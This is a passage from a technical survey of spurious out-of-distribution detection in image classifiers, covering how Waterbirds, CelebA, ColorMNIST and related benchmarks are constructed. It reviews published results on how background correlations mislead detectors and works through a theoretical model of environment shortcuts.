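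Their conventional OOD images are blue digits from 2 to 9, and their spurious ones are the same digits in red and green, so the two sets differ only in colour. Places scenes and images of bald men differ from SVHN images in more than the environment. The coloured digits, though artificial, therefore give the cleanest evidence about the effect of a familiar environment.

### Different tests under the same names

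Papers that report spurious OOD results "on Waterbirds" and "on CelebA" have not all run the same tests.

| | Ming and colleagues | Zhang and Ranganath | Zohrabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, r | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.9 |
| CelebA label | Grey hair or not | Blond hair or not | Blond hair or not |
| CelebA, r | 0.7, about 0.8 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.9 |
| Conventional OOD for both | SVHN, LSUN, iSUN | SVHN | SVHN, LSUN, iSUN |
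| Main network | ResNet-18, trained on the task | ResNet-18, trained on the task | ResNet-50, pretrained and left unchanged |

Men are usually in the "grey" class in the grey-hair version of the task and in the "not blond" class in the blond-hair version. A network that relies on gender will label a bald man "grey" in the first, which is wrong, and "not blond" in the second, which is arguably true. Both versions remain in use, and *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* uses the grey-hair task at r ≈ 0.8.

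Leaving out images to change r may also change the size of the training set, and then either change could explain a difference in detection. Zhang and Ranganath avoided this by using 5,548 training images for CelebA at every correlation strength. The rarest group in CelebA's training set, blond men, has 1,387 images. At r = 0.5 all four groups must be equally large, so the largest possible set without duplicates has 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 images. The same reasoning gives 4 × 182 = 728 validation images and 4 × 180 = 720 test images. This method leaves about 97% of the training images unused.

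Zhang and Ranganath also gave the validation set the same correlation as the training set, instead of balancing it. This makes choosing a model harder, since a network that relies on the background does well on that validation set.

The in-distribution test set is balanced at every value of r, and this affects FPR95. The FPR95 threshold rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of in-distribution images. Suppose these are all birds on unusual backgrounds. In a balanced test set, such birds make up half of the images, so the threshold rejects a tenth of them. In a test set with r = 0.9, they make up only a tenth of the images, so the threshold rejects half of them. The threshold is then higher, and fewer images of lakes are accepted as in-distribution. The same network and scoring method can therefore have very different FPR95 values on the two test sets.

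Two Waterbirds datasets made with identical settings can differ because the script pairs birds with scenes at random. Zhang and Ranganath generated the dataset with several random seeds and found drastically different results for ordinary training.

The last row of the table matters for interpreting r. When researchers train the whole network on Waterbirds, the correlation can influence every feature the network computes. Zohrabi and colleagues mostly leave a pretrained network unchanged and use the Waterbirds training set only to fit the detector, so the correlation can influence only the detector. For one comparison, they also trained the networks on Waterbirds.

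*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) studies a "zero-shot" setting, in which the detector uses the image-and-caption model CLIP and needs only the names of the classes. An image is OOD if it belongs to none of those classes, whatever the pretraining data contained. An empty lake is still a sensible test image, but there is no training set that pairs water with waterbirds, so there is no correlation r to vary. For the same reason, Zohrabi and colleagues object to comparing zero-shot results with the others.

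### UrbanCars and Spurious ImageNet

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and one environment feature. Zohrabi and colleagues added test sets that relax these limits, including two from existing datasets.

UrbanCars is a composite dataset like Waterbirds. Each image shows a car on a background from Places, with another object to the right of the car. The classes are urban and country cars, and the background and object are usually of the same type as the car. In the training set that Zohrabi and colleagues generated, the background and the object each match the class 95% of the time. Both match for 3,606 of the 3,996 country cars (about 90%), and neither matches for 10.

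One set of spurious OOD images without the car contains only backgrounds, and the other contains backgrounds with the extra object. Zohrabi and colleagues found the second set harder, as they expected, and used it for their main results. It also better tests whether a detector responds to the missing car. Every training image contains both the car and the extra object, so a detector could reject a bare street because either one is missing. When the extra object is present, only the car is missing, so a detector can't succeed just by responding to an empty foreground.

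Spurious ImageNet uses real photographs and covers many more classes. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also learn environment features, though nobody designed the correlations. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no bird in it. Spurious ImageNet collects such photographs for 100 ImageNet classes from Flickr and OpenImages, another large image collection. Zohrabi and colleagues treat those 100 classes as in-distribution and the collected photographs as spurious OOD.

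They describe two kinds of case. In most, an environment feature alone is enough to make the classifier predict a class, as with the feeder. In the others, two trained classes share the feature, but the classifier tends to predict one of them. For example, a jet of water can appear with a fountain or a fireboat, but the classifier predicts "fireboat".

The photographs are realistic, but the experimenter can't control the correlation. There are no environment labels, so r is unknown and nobody can retrain at a lower value to see whether detection improves. Classifiers also consistently get these photographs wrong, so the photographs are presumably not a random sample of feeders without hummingbirds. A high error rate on them shows that the failure exists, but not how often it would occur in a garden.

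### A recipe for other datasets

The following steps combine the best features of the sets above and work for any dataset where each image has a class label and an environment label.

1. List the trained classes Y and the environments E, and decide which visible part of an image makes its label true. Check that the environment can occur without that part. (Water can occur without a bird, but a bird's own colouring can't.)
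2. Count the images in every group. With two classes and two environments, if the smallest group has n images, the largest training set that allows every r from 0.5 upwards has 4n images. For composite images this limit doesn't apply, since one can paste more.
3. Build a training set of the same size N for several values of r, including 0.5 as a control. With equal classes, each usual group gets rN/2 images and each unusual group gets (1 − r)N/2. For N = 5,548 and r = 0.7, these are about 1,942 and 832.
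4. Set aside an in-distribution test set with equal groups, and use it for every r. Give the validation set the correlation of the training set, or state that it is balanced.
5. Collect spurious OOD images for every environment in E, preferably from the same source as the training environments. Look through them and remove any that contain a label feature of a trained class.
6. Keep images with another object separate from images with no object. If the training images are composites, paste the foreign objects in the same way.
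7. Collect conventional OOD images that show the same foreign objects in environments outside E, as with the blue digits. Standard sets such as SVHN can be added for comparison with earlier papers, provided they contain none of the trained classes.
8. Train a network on each training set, and check its accuracy on every group before testing detection. If a detector has settings to tune on OOD images, use different images from those in the test.
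9. Compute the detection scores, and report FPR95 and AUROC separately for each environment and each kind of OOD image. Repeat the training several times and, for composite datasets, generate the images again with new random seeds.

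## How these splits differ from holding out whole classes

Researchers more often build an OOD test set from class labels alone. In a *class-holdout split*, they leave some classes out of training and use images of those classes as the OOD examples. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, describe the standard version on CIFAR-10. The researcher picks six of the ten classes at random and trains only on their images, which make up 30,000 of the 50,000 training images. The test set has 6,000 images of the six known classes and 4,000 of the other four, and the detector has to tell the two groups apart. The result depends on which classes are left out, so researchers usually repeat the test with five different choices and average the AUROC.

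The foreign classes can also come from a second dataset. For example, researchers often train on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and test on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, such as apples and bottles.

In the formal model, an image from a held-out class has Ȳ ∉ Y, like a spurious OOD image. But it need not have e ∈ E, because the environments in a held-out class are whatever its photographs happen to show. If the held-out CIFAR-10 classes include ships, most of those images probably show water, which may be rare in the six remaining classes. If birds are held out but aeroplanes remain, many of the bird images show a familiar sky. The split doesn't control for this overlap in environments, which varies from one random split to the next.

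### Gulls over water, and water alone

Suppose a researcher removes every gull from Waterbirds, pastes the remaining birds onto water and forest scenes as before, and trains a classifier to name each bird's species. One OOD test set contains the removed gulls on water backgrounds, and another contains water scenes with no bird.

Of three idealized detectors, the first accepts any image with a familiar background, the second accepts any image with a bird in it, and the third accepts only birds of a trained species. Each gives a score of 1 to the images it accepts and 0 to the rest, so all three give 1 to every in-distribution image. If a detector also gives 1 to every OOD image, every comparison between an in-distribution image and an OOD image is a tie, so its AUROC is 50% and its FPR95 is 100%.

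| What the detector uses | Gulls over water (AUROC / FPR95) | Water alone (AUROC / FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 50% / 100% | 50% / 100% |
| Whether there is a bird | 50% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| Species of the bird | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The background detector and the bird detector score the same on the gull test. The bird detector and the species detector score the same on the water test, so a perfect score on the water test's empty lakes is not evidence that a detector would flag an unfamiliar bird.

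This example works only because the labels are species. With the usual two labels, a gull is still a waterbird even if the network has never seen one, so the species detector would be wrong to reject it. *ImageNet-OOD* describes the same problem for a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. If that classifier has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, it is unclear whether a cat is out-of-distribution. In Waterbirds, the problem affects every held-out species, because "landbird" covers all the birds that "waterbird" does not. A detection test that uses the dataset's own labels therefore needs images of something other than birds.

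### Errors in both directions

Now suppose the gulls stay in their original photographs. In 80% of them, the gull is standing on a beach or in a car park, and neither setting appears in the training images. The other 20% show gulls on familiar-looking lakes. If q is the share of OOD images with a foreign environment, the background detector gets

AUROC = q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0.5 = (1 + q) / 2

FPR95 = 1 − q

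The detector can't tell a gull from a duck or an empty lake, yet with q = 0.8 its AUROC is 90% and its FPR95 is 20%, which would be good results for a real detector. If all the gulls were on lakes, q would be 0 and it would perform at chance.

When q = 0, the held-out images are all spurious OOD images, whether or not the researcher intended this. The error can then go in the opposite direction, because a detector may respond correctly to the unfamiliar bird but still accept the image when the familiar water raises its score. The poor result alone doesn't show whether the cause is the water or the gulls' resemblance to the trained species. Pasting the same gulls onto a foreign background would help distinguish these causes, since only the environment would change.

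### Benchmarks that limit other kinds of shift

Several benchmarks try to change the class while keeping the images otherwise similar. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues do this by taking some of the foreign classes from the same source as the training data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of Tiny Images, so their photographs should differ little in how they were collected and processed. Zhang and colleagues call this a *near-OOD* test. Their *far-OOD* tests use images that differ more from the training set, such as house numbers and textures.

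How much detectors seem to have improved depends on the choice of test. In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 results on ImageNet, the detector ASH, which discards most of a network's weaker activations before computing a score, had an AUROC of 95.7% on far-OOD images, compared with 85.2% for the maximum softmax probability. On near-OOD images, the figures were 78.2% and 76.0%. But the ImageNet groups are partly circular, because Zhang and colleagues sorted those test sets by how difficult detectors found them. They sorted the CIFAR test sets by content, and near-OOD images in those sets are not always harder. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD images and 77.8% on far-OOD images.

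The Semantic Shift Benchmark, from Vaze and colleagues, controls how similar the unseen classes are to the trained ones. It includes collections of birds, cars and aircraft, where classes are clearly defined, such as by species. For ImageNet, it has an "Easy" and a "Hard" set of 1,000 unseen classes each, chosen by how close their meanings are to those of the trained classes. *SmoothOperator* (2026), which is about recognizing unseen classes that closely resemble known ones, uses the benchmark. The benchmark's bird photographs come from CUB, which also supplied the birds for Waterbirds, but unlike Waterbirds, it keeps the original backgrounds for both trained and unseen classes.

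*ImageNet-OOD* does the most to remove other differences. Its dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes, all from the larger collection that includes the standard thousand ImageNet classes. The researchers removed every class that was broader or narrower than a trained one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the trained class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because the category tree handles them inconsistently, and then spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye. Because the dataset contains no animals, it can't be used for anything like the gull test.

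Newer detectors lost much of their apparent advantage on this dataset. The figures below are AUROCs from 2023, averaged over 13 networks trained on ImageNet. OpenImage-O is an earlier OOD test set from a different source.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |

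ASH beat the softmax baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trailed it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. The two test sets also contain different classes, so this comparison doesn't prove that the change of source produced the earlier gains. Two further experiments make that explanation more likely.

In one experiment, the researchers divided ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, into subsets and used a separate network's features to measure each subset's distance from the training images. At similar distances, the energy score and ViM detected the change of style better than the change of class. The other experiment used networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so a detector based on it should have an AUROC of about 50% on any dataset. The detectors stayed near 50% on ImageNet-OOD but tended to reject blurred photographs and accept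 noisy ones, so some of what they respond to is evidently present before any training.

Taking all images from one source limits differences in style, but not in background. Ships from the same collection will still mostly appear on water, and trucks on roads. None of these benchmarks controls the environment of each OOD image the way a spurious OOD split does.

### Two meanings of "near"

Ming and colleagues describe spurious OOD as a form of near-distribution test, but not in the usual sense of "near". In a usual near test, such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the unfamiliar objects resemble those in the training set. In the Waterbirds split, a boat doesn't look much like a duck and counts as near only because both appear on water.

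It is clearer to treat the similarity of the label feature and the sharing of the environment as separate axes. Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, does this formally. The environment decides whether an image is spurious or conventional OOD, and either kind can also be *fine-grained* OOD if its label feature resembles that of a trained class. For the species classifier trained without gulls, the combinations are:

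| | Environment known from training | Environment foreign to training |
|---|---|---|
| Label feature similar to a trained class | A gull on a lake | A gull in a car park |
| Label feature unlike any trained class | A boat on a lake | A cat indoors |

An empty lake is most like the boat, but it doesn't quite fit in either row because it has nothing to compare with the birds in the training set.

Regmi's example of fine-grained OOD for Waterbirds is a hen, which has the same problem as the gull. A hen lives on land, so "landbird" is arguably the correct label.

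Regmi's results suggest that spurious and fine-grained OOD splits test different abilities. On the spurious OOD images for Waterbirds, ASH had an AUROC of 87.0%, and the relative Mahalanobis score had 71.6%. (This score is the distance from an image's features to the nearest class, minus their distance to the training data as a whole.) On fine-grained OOD images of aircraft, the order reversed, with 74.0% for ASH and 86.8% for relative Mahalanobis. The order also reversed on cars. However, the aircraft and car datasets have many more classes than Waterbirds, which has only two, and this could also have affected the ranking.

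### Animals MetaCoCo

Zohrabi and colleagues combined the two designs in 2025. Their dataset, Animals MetaCoCo, has 31,625 real photographs of 26 kinds of animal. They selected the photographs from the MetaCoCo collection, corrected labels and removed duplicates. Each photograph has one of eight background labels: at home, autumn, dim, grass, in cage, on snow, rock or water. In each round, they hold out two animals as the OOD classes and treat the other 24 as in-distribution.

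Every background appears with more than two animals, and even the rarest, "at home", appears with six. So whichever two animals are held out, every background in their photographs still occurs with some of the remaining animals, and every held-out image meets the definition of spurious OOD. For example, 425 of the 553 dolphin photographs show water, but so do 6,102 photographs of other animals.

The backgrounds predict the classes only weakly, though. The published counts imply that a classifier that always chose the most common animal for each background would be right on 10.9% of the photographs, compared with 6.5% for always answering "sheep". The same background-only approach gets 95% on the standard Waterbirds training set. Zohrabi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are weaker than in their other datasets. An error on Animals MetaCoCo may therefore be due less to a misleading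 background than to a held-out animal's similarity to another class, such as a wolf's to a dog.

The results below are for their unchanged ResNet-50, and the last column averages SVHN, LSUN and iSUN.

| Detector | Held-out animals, AUROC | Held-out animals, FPR95 | Conventional OOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPROD | 82.1% | 70.1% | 100.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 81.9% | 83.4% | 93.0% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 84.8% | 96.8% |
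| Maximum softmax probability | 79.7% | 83.8% | 92.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 79.9% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.9% | 93.0% | 99.4% |

SPROD, the paper's own detector, leads by only 0.2 points in AUROC, but its FPR95 is almost 10 points lower than the next best detector's in the table. It is unclear how meaningful that FPR95 gap is, because the paper gives the standard deviation of SPROD's FPR95 as 12.0 points in one place and 1.2 in another. Even the best detector accepts about 70% of the held-out animals as known at the threshold that keeps 95% of the known ones.

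As on Waterbirds, the large drop from the last column doesn't isolate the effect of a shared environment, because the label feature changes too. The perfect scores may also be inflated, because Zohrabi and colleagues used a resized version of LSUN. Zhang and colleagues exclude that version from OpenOOD v1.5 because visible artifacts make its images trivial to detect.

The background labels would allow a cleaner comparison. One could remove every snow photograph from training, hold out foxes, and compare the 160 foxes on snow with the 367 on grass. Both sets would show an animal absent from training, but only the snow set would also have a background absent from training.

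The detectors rank very differently here than on Waterbirds. With the same ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 62.9% here, compared with 90.2% on Waterbirds at r = 0.9, while the relative Mahalanobis score had 81.9%, compared with 59.4%. This may be because an empty lake is unlike the training data as a whole, so subtracting the distance to that data removes the signal that would mark the lake as out-of-distribution. A held-out fox is still an animal in a familiar place, and the subtraction may preserve what distinguishes it from the animals in the training data.

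Better networks also helped detect the held-out animals but not the bald men in CelebA. All figures below are AUROCs from Zohrabi and colleagues. DINOv2 is a network pretrained on unlabeled images.

| Pretrained network | Animals, softmax | Animals, SPROD | CelebA, softmax | CelebA, SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.4% | 75.5% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 77.5% | 78.1% | 41.9% | 61.4% |
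| ResNet-50 | 79.7% | 82.1% | 46.0% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 81.2% | 83.1% | 44.9% | 62.8% |
| DINOv2 (small) | 87.6% | 91.2% | 34.0% | 63.4% |

The improvement on animals agrees with a 2021 study of class-holdout splits, in which Vaze and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at detecting unknown ones. The correlation was 0.95 across the standard small datasets. But pretraining may account for part of the gain. Photographs of foxes and wolves are common in large image collections, so these networks' pretraining probably included many of the "unknown" animals. Vaze and colleagues give a similar warning about one of their own networks, whose pretraining included some of the held-out classes.

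The same explanation should apply to CelebA, since large image collections presumably also contain many bald men, yet SPROD's AUROC there stayed between 61% and 64%. On Waterbirds, the softmax score was no better with ResNet-101 (65.5%) than with ResNet-18 (68.1%), although it reached 80.1% with DINOv2. A network that is better at distinguishing animals should also be better at detecting unfamiliar ones, but that ability is of little use when an out-of-distribution face differs from familiar faces only in having no hair.

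## How the correlation misleads a detector

If a detector accepts a photo of an empty lake because the background is familiar, it should accept more of these photos when its network was trained on a stronger correlation. Ming and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training the same kind of network at several correlation strengths and measuring out-of-distribution detection at each one.

### Detection at different correlation strengths

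They trained a ResNet-18 by ERM, used the energy score as the detection score, and ran each setting four times. The table gives averages over the four runs, with standard deviations after the ± sign. The second column shows the share of training images in a usual environment, because ColorMNIST defines r differently. The last column averages the three conventional OOD sets.

| Training set | Share in usual environment | Spurious OOD, FPR95 | Spurious OOD, AUROC | Conventional OOD, FPR95 |
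|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, r = 0.5 | 50% | 59.9% ± 12.4 | 88.5% | 19.2% |
| Waterbirds, r = 0.7 | 70% | 74.2% ± 13.1 | 81.0% | 37.4% |
| Waterbirds, r = 0.9 | 90% | 74.4% ± 12.5 | 79.8% | 51.3% |
| CelebA, r = 0.7 | 70% | 70.2% ± 1.8 | 83.3% | 12.1% |
| CelebA, r ≈ 0.8 | 83% | 71.3% ± 4.1 | 82.0% | 13.9% |
| ColorMNIST, r = 0.25 | 50% | 5.4% ± 1.8 | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| ColorMNIST, r = 0.35 | 70% | 13.5% ± 1.9 | 94.9% | 0.4% |
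| ColorMNIST, r = 0.45 | 90% | 30.5% ± 10.4 | 86.7% | 7.6% |

In every row, the detector accepts far more spurious OOD images than conventional ones. Ming and colleagues also conclude that a stronger correlation severely worsens detection. All three datasets support this conclusion, but ColorMNIST supports it much more strongly than the other two.

On Waterbirds, FPR95 rises by 14.5 points between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9. With four runs, the standard error of each average is half its standard deviation, or about 6 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 9 points, so the rise could easily be chance. All but 0.2 points of it occurs between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7. On CelebA, the rise is 1.1 points with a standard error of about 2, which is no evidence of an effect, but r changes so little there that a large rise would be unlikely anyway. On ColorMNIST, FPR95 rises by 25 points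 with a standard error of about 5, and it increases at both steps in r.

Across Waterbirds runs at r = 0.5, the standard deviation of the networks' accuracy on in-distribution images was only 0.05 points, but the standard deviation of their FPR95 was 12.4 points. Networks that are equally good at classifying birds can therefore respond very differently to a picture of a lake with no bird. Ordinary training doesn't determine that response, because every training image contains a bird.

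The rows where only half of the images are in a usual environment serve as controls. On ColorMNIST, the control FPR95 is 5.4%, so most of the 30.5% at the strongest setting seems to come from the correlation. On Waterbirds, the control is 59.9%, so the correlation can account for at most about 15 of the 74 points at r = 0.9, and something else makes bare scenery hard to reject. The networks, which were pretrained on other photographs, may respond strongly to scenery whether or not it predicts the label.

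Detection of conventional OOD images on Waterbirds also got worse. Its FPR95 rose by 32 points, more than for spurious OOD images, so the gap between the two shrank from 41 points to 23. If the correlation only made familiar water backgrounds look more like waterbirds, it should not have affected conventional images such as house numbers. On ColorMNIST, however, the gap widened from 5 points to 23.

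A likely explanation is that the correlation also lowers the scores of real birds on the unusual background. The threshold then has to drop to keep 95% of the birds, which lets in more images of every kind.

### Replications

Zhang and Ranganath repeated the comparison in 2023 with five random seeds and four scores computed from the logits, including the softmax and energy scores. Detection of spurious OOD images got worse as r rose from 0.5 to 0.9 on all three of their datasets, and in some cases AUROC fell to 50% or lower. These results are better evidence for the effect than the 2021 Waterbirds and CelebA figures because they come from equal-sized training sets and a wider range of r on CelebA.

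The absolute numbers differ from those of Ming and colleagues, partly because the datasets differ. But in one direct comparison, on Waterbirds at r = 0.7 with the energy score, the two papers report similar AUROCs of 82.1% and 81.0%.

For conventional OOD images, the replication doesn't show a consistent decline. These are the AUROCs of the softmax score for ordinarily trained networks:

| Training set | Conventional OOD images | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
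|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | House numbers | 97.0% | 91.5% |
| CelebA | House numbers | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Coloured digits | Blue digits | 73.6% | 85.0% |

The blue digits, if anything, became easier to detect, although the results varied a lot between seeds. This fits Zhang and Ranganath's suggestion that the failures occur because, under a strong correlation, the network's output f(x) comes close to a function g(z) of the environment alone. A network that has learned to tell red from green would then give confident outputs for any red or green digit. Blue is neither colour, so the network's output for a blue digit can look different, and the detector can still flag it.

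In 2025, Zohrabi and colleagues compared Waterbirds at r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 and found the same general decline, which was larger for scores computed from the network's outputs than for those computed from its features. They saw it even in pretrained networks left unchanged, whose features the correlation can't have altered.

### Which label the network chooses

High false positive rates show that the detector accepts spurious OOD images, but they don't show that it does so because of the environment. Ming and colleagues therefore also checked which labels the networks gave these images.

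The Waterbirds networks classified scenes without birds largely by background. Changing the scenery from land to water raised the average share of "waterbird" answers from 19.3% to 93.9%. A preference for the more common class can't explain this, because landbirds are more common in the usual version of the dataset.

Ming and colleagues don't report these shares separately for each r. At r = 0.5, water and waterbirds are uncorrelated in the training data, so a network should label both kinds of scene "waterbird" about equally often. Checking this would show how much of the sorting by background comes from the correlation.

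In CelebA, a network labelled 86.5% of the bald men "grey hair". According to Ming and colleagues, the training set had 6,136 men and 1,262 women with grey hair, and 1,262 men and 6,136 women with other hair colours. The two classes are equally large, so a preference for the larger class can't explain the 86.5%.

This evidence is weaker than the Waterbirds evidence. There are no bald women for comparison, and bald men, like people with grey hair, are probably older than the average celebrity, so a network that relied on wrinkles would produce much the same outputs as one that relied on gender. Some bald men also have grey beards or a fringe of grey hair, which are nearly the label feature itself.

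Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found similar behaviour in ImageNet classifiers. They split each class's logit into contributions from visual patterns, and a person then looked for patterns that showed something other than the class's object. After about 13 hours of this, and a check by a second person, they had 322 such features in 233 of the thousand classes. They then collected the Spurious ImageNet photographs, which show such a feature without the class's object. Four classifiers gave these photographs the class's label. Some photographs of bees on a bird feeder were still labelled "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the trained classes.

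The feeder is clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%, so r, as defined for Waterbirds, would be at most 0.3. Despite this low r, the label is always "hummingbird" when the feeder is present, because the feeder appears in no other class. The chance of the label given the environment matters more to a classifier than the chance of the environment given the label, which r measures. In Waterbirds the two chances rise together, so r is a reasonable summary there.

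Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the feature's positive contribution from the logit without retraining the network. The classifiers became less likely to give the class's label to photographs of the feature alone, and their accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. This is more direct evidence of causation than the Waterbirds percentages, because the intervention changed only the feature's contribution.

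### A shortcut that works in every environment

Ming and colleagues explain theoretically why a classifier can be confident about an image with no label feature. They use a model from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), a paper on training methods meant to find features whose relation to the label stays the same across several data sources.

Let y = 1 stand for "waterbird" and y = −1 for "landbird", and let η be the probability that y = 1. The label feature and the environment feature are lists of numbers with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions:

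z_inv ~ N(y · μ_inv, σ_inv² · I)

z_e ~ N(y · μ_e, σ_e² · I)

The average label feature is therefore μ_inv for waterbirds and −μ_inv for landbirds, and the features of individual birds scatter around these averages with standard deviation σ_inv in every direction. The environment feature works the same way, except that μ_e and σ_e differ between environments.

Here, "environment" means a source of data, such as one photographer's collection, that contains both classes and in which the background correlates with the label. In Waterbirds, each environment is a single background, so both classes in an environment share it and it cannot predict the label there.

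For two Gaussian classes with averages μ and −μ and the same spread, the best classifier compares the squared distances from z to the two averages:

log [P(y = 1 | z) / P(y = −1 | z)] = (‖z + μ‖² − ‖z − μ‖²) / (2σ²) + log(η / (1 − η)) = 2μᵀz / σ² + log(η / (1 − η))

The best weights are therefore 2μ/σ². The best classifier for a single environment weights both the bird and the background, because both carry information about the label. This alone explains why ERM uses the background.

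It might seem that several environments would solve the problem. If the best weight for a background feature changes from one environment to another, one could discard the feature as unreliable. But some combination of background features may have the same best weight everywhere. Formally, this is a direction p of length one for which

pᵀμ_e / σ_e² = β in every training environment e

where β is a positive number. The combination pᵀz_e then has average y · βσ_e² and variance σ_e², so its best weight is 2βσ_e²/σ_e² = 2β, which doesn't depend on the environment.

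Suppose there are two photo collections, and the background has only two features, its blueness and its flatness. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Collection 1 | Collection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average blueness for waterbirds | 1 | 2 |
| Average flatness for waterbirds | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Variance, σ_e² | 1 | 4 |
| Best weight for blueness alone | 2 | 1 |
| Best weight for flatness alone | 1 | 1.75 |
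| Best weight for 0.6 × blueness + 0.8 × flatness | 2 | 2 |

The combination of blueness and flatness has a stable weight across the two collections, with p = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1, but neither feature does on its own. A method that keeps whatever is stable would keep this shortcut, even though it contains no information about birds.

Finding p means solving one equation per environment, with one unknown per background feature. A solution exists if there are no more environments than background features and the averages μ_e are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). In this example, a third environment would normally rule out the shortcut, since two unknowns can't usually satisfy three equations. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the image is a linear function of the features and there are more environments than background features, a classifier that is optimal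 in every environment must ignore the background, except in degenerate cases. Real backgrounds take many numbers to describe, so a dataset would need many environments.

The shortcut also lowers the training error, because it provides information that the bird doesn't. When the classes are equally common, the combination of background features alone classifies 84% of the images correctly in collection 1 and 98% in collection 2. If the birds' visible features identified only 80% of the images correctly, a classifier that ignored the birds would be more accurate in both collections.

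### The confidence formula

Now take an image that has no label feature, such as an empty lake. Ming and colleagues assume that whatever stands in place of the bird favours neither class, so its contribution μ_invᵀz_inv is zero. Only the shortcut and the class frequencies remain:

P(waterbird | image) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2β · pᵀz_e + log(η / (1 − η)))))

Solving for the projection pᵀz_e that gives a chosen confidence c,

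pᵀz_e = (1 / 2β) · log[c(1 − η) / (η(1 − c))]

With equally common classes, η = 0.5 and the class frequencies cancel. For β = 1 and c = 0.95,

pᵀz_e = ½ · log(0.95 / 0.05) = ½ · 2.944 = 1.47

An image of a lake with a projection of 1.47 therefore gets the label "waterbird" with 95% confidence. A projection of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 88%, and 2.3 gives 99%. The theorem is that for any confidence below 100%, some projection reaches it.

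If the classifier used only the label feature and the classes were equal in size, the exponent would be zero and every empty lake would get 50%, the lowest confidence possible with two classes. With the class sizes in the usual Waterbirds training set, every empty lake would get 77% for "landbird", because the prediction would depend only on the class frequencies.

### Why the lake can score higher than the bird

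High confidence on the lake is a problem for detection only if real birds don't score higher, and the same formula shows when that happens. Suppose a waterbird's own features add 4 to the log-odds (another invented number), and its background adds or subtracts 2.94, the contribution from the example above.

| Image | Log-odds for "waterbird" | Confidence in the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 4 + 2.94 = 6.94 | 99.9% |
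| Empty lake | 0 + 2.94 = 2.94 | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 4 − 2.94 = 1.06 | 74% |
| Cat indoors, with a neutral background | 0 | 50% |

The lake scores higher than a waterbird on land. This happens whenever the bird's contribution is less than twice the background's, so the background can mislead the detector even when it contributes less than the bird. The classifier still labels the waterbird on land correctly here, and would reach 100% accuracy on the group test. A threshold low enough to accept that bird also accepts the lake, but still rejects the cat.

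If the background's contribution grows to 3.8, confidence in the waterbird on land drops to 55%. The threshold must then drop almost to the cat's 50%, and in a real test, where scores vary, the detector would accept some cats as well. This would explain why conventional detection got worse along with spurious detection in the 2021 Waterbirds experiments.

Zohrabi and colleagues describe the same two-sided effect. In their experiments with an unchanged ResNet-50 and the strongest correlations, the energy score had an AUROC of 62.0% on Waterbirds, 45.4% on CelebA and 38.4% on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars result is well below chance, which suggests that something in those images raises their scores. The CelebA result is within about 1.5 standard deviations of chance.

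### How much follows from the theorem

The theorem proves that confidently misclassified inputs exist, but does not show how common they are. Their frequency can vary widely between photo collections, even with the same classifier and confidence formula. Suppose that empty lakes have the same backgrounds as waterbird photographs from the same collection. In collection 1, the projection then has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 32% of the lakes have a projection above 1.47. In collection 2, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so about 90% do. In a third collection with σ_e = 0.5 and the same β, the average would be 0.25, and fewer than 1% would.

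It is also easy to prove merely that a high-confidence image exists in this model, because a Gaussian variable has no upper limit. With β = 0.01, the background would have almost no effect on the classifier's confidence for ordinary images, but an image with a projection of 147, which would essentially never occur, would still receive 95% confidence. The theorem therefore holds whether a classifier would make an excellent detector or a terrible one, and only experiments can show which kind a trained network is.

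The proof also doesn't require a familiar environment. An indoor scene with a projection of 1.47 would get the same 95% as the lake. Lakes are more likely to mislead the detector because training pushed their projections in one direction, whereas an unfamiliar room could have any projection, including one near zero. This difference between spurious and conventional OOD images is plausible, and the experiments support it, but it isn't part of the theorem.

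The formula also describes only the output's confidence. It determines the gap between the two logits but not their overall size, which the energy score also uses, and it ignores how far an image's features are from those of the training images. In the model, an empty lake has a label feature midway between the two classes. If each class average is three standard deviations from that midpoint, very few real birds are near it, however confident the classifier is. When Ming and colleagues plotted the features of their CelebA network, the bald men did lie between the two hair-colour clusters, though some overlapped with them. The network's features may therefore still contain the information needed to reject many of these images, even when its confidence does not.

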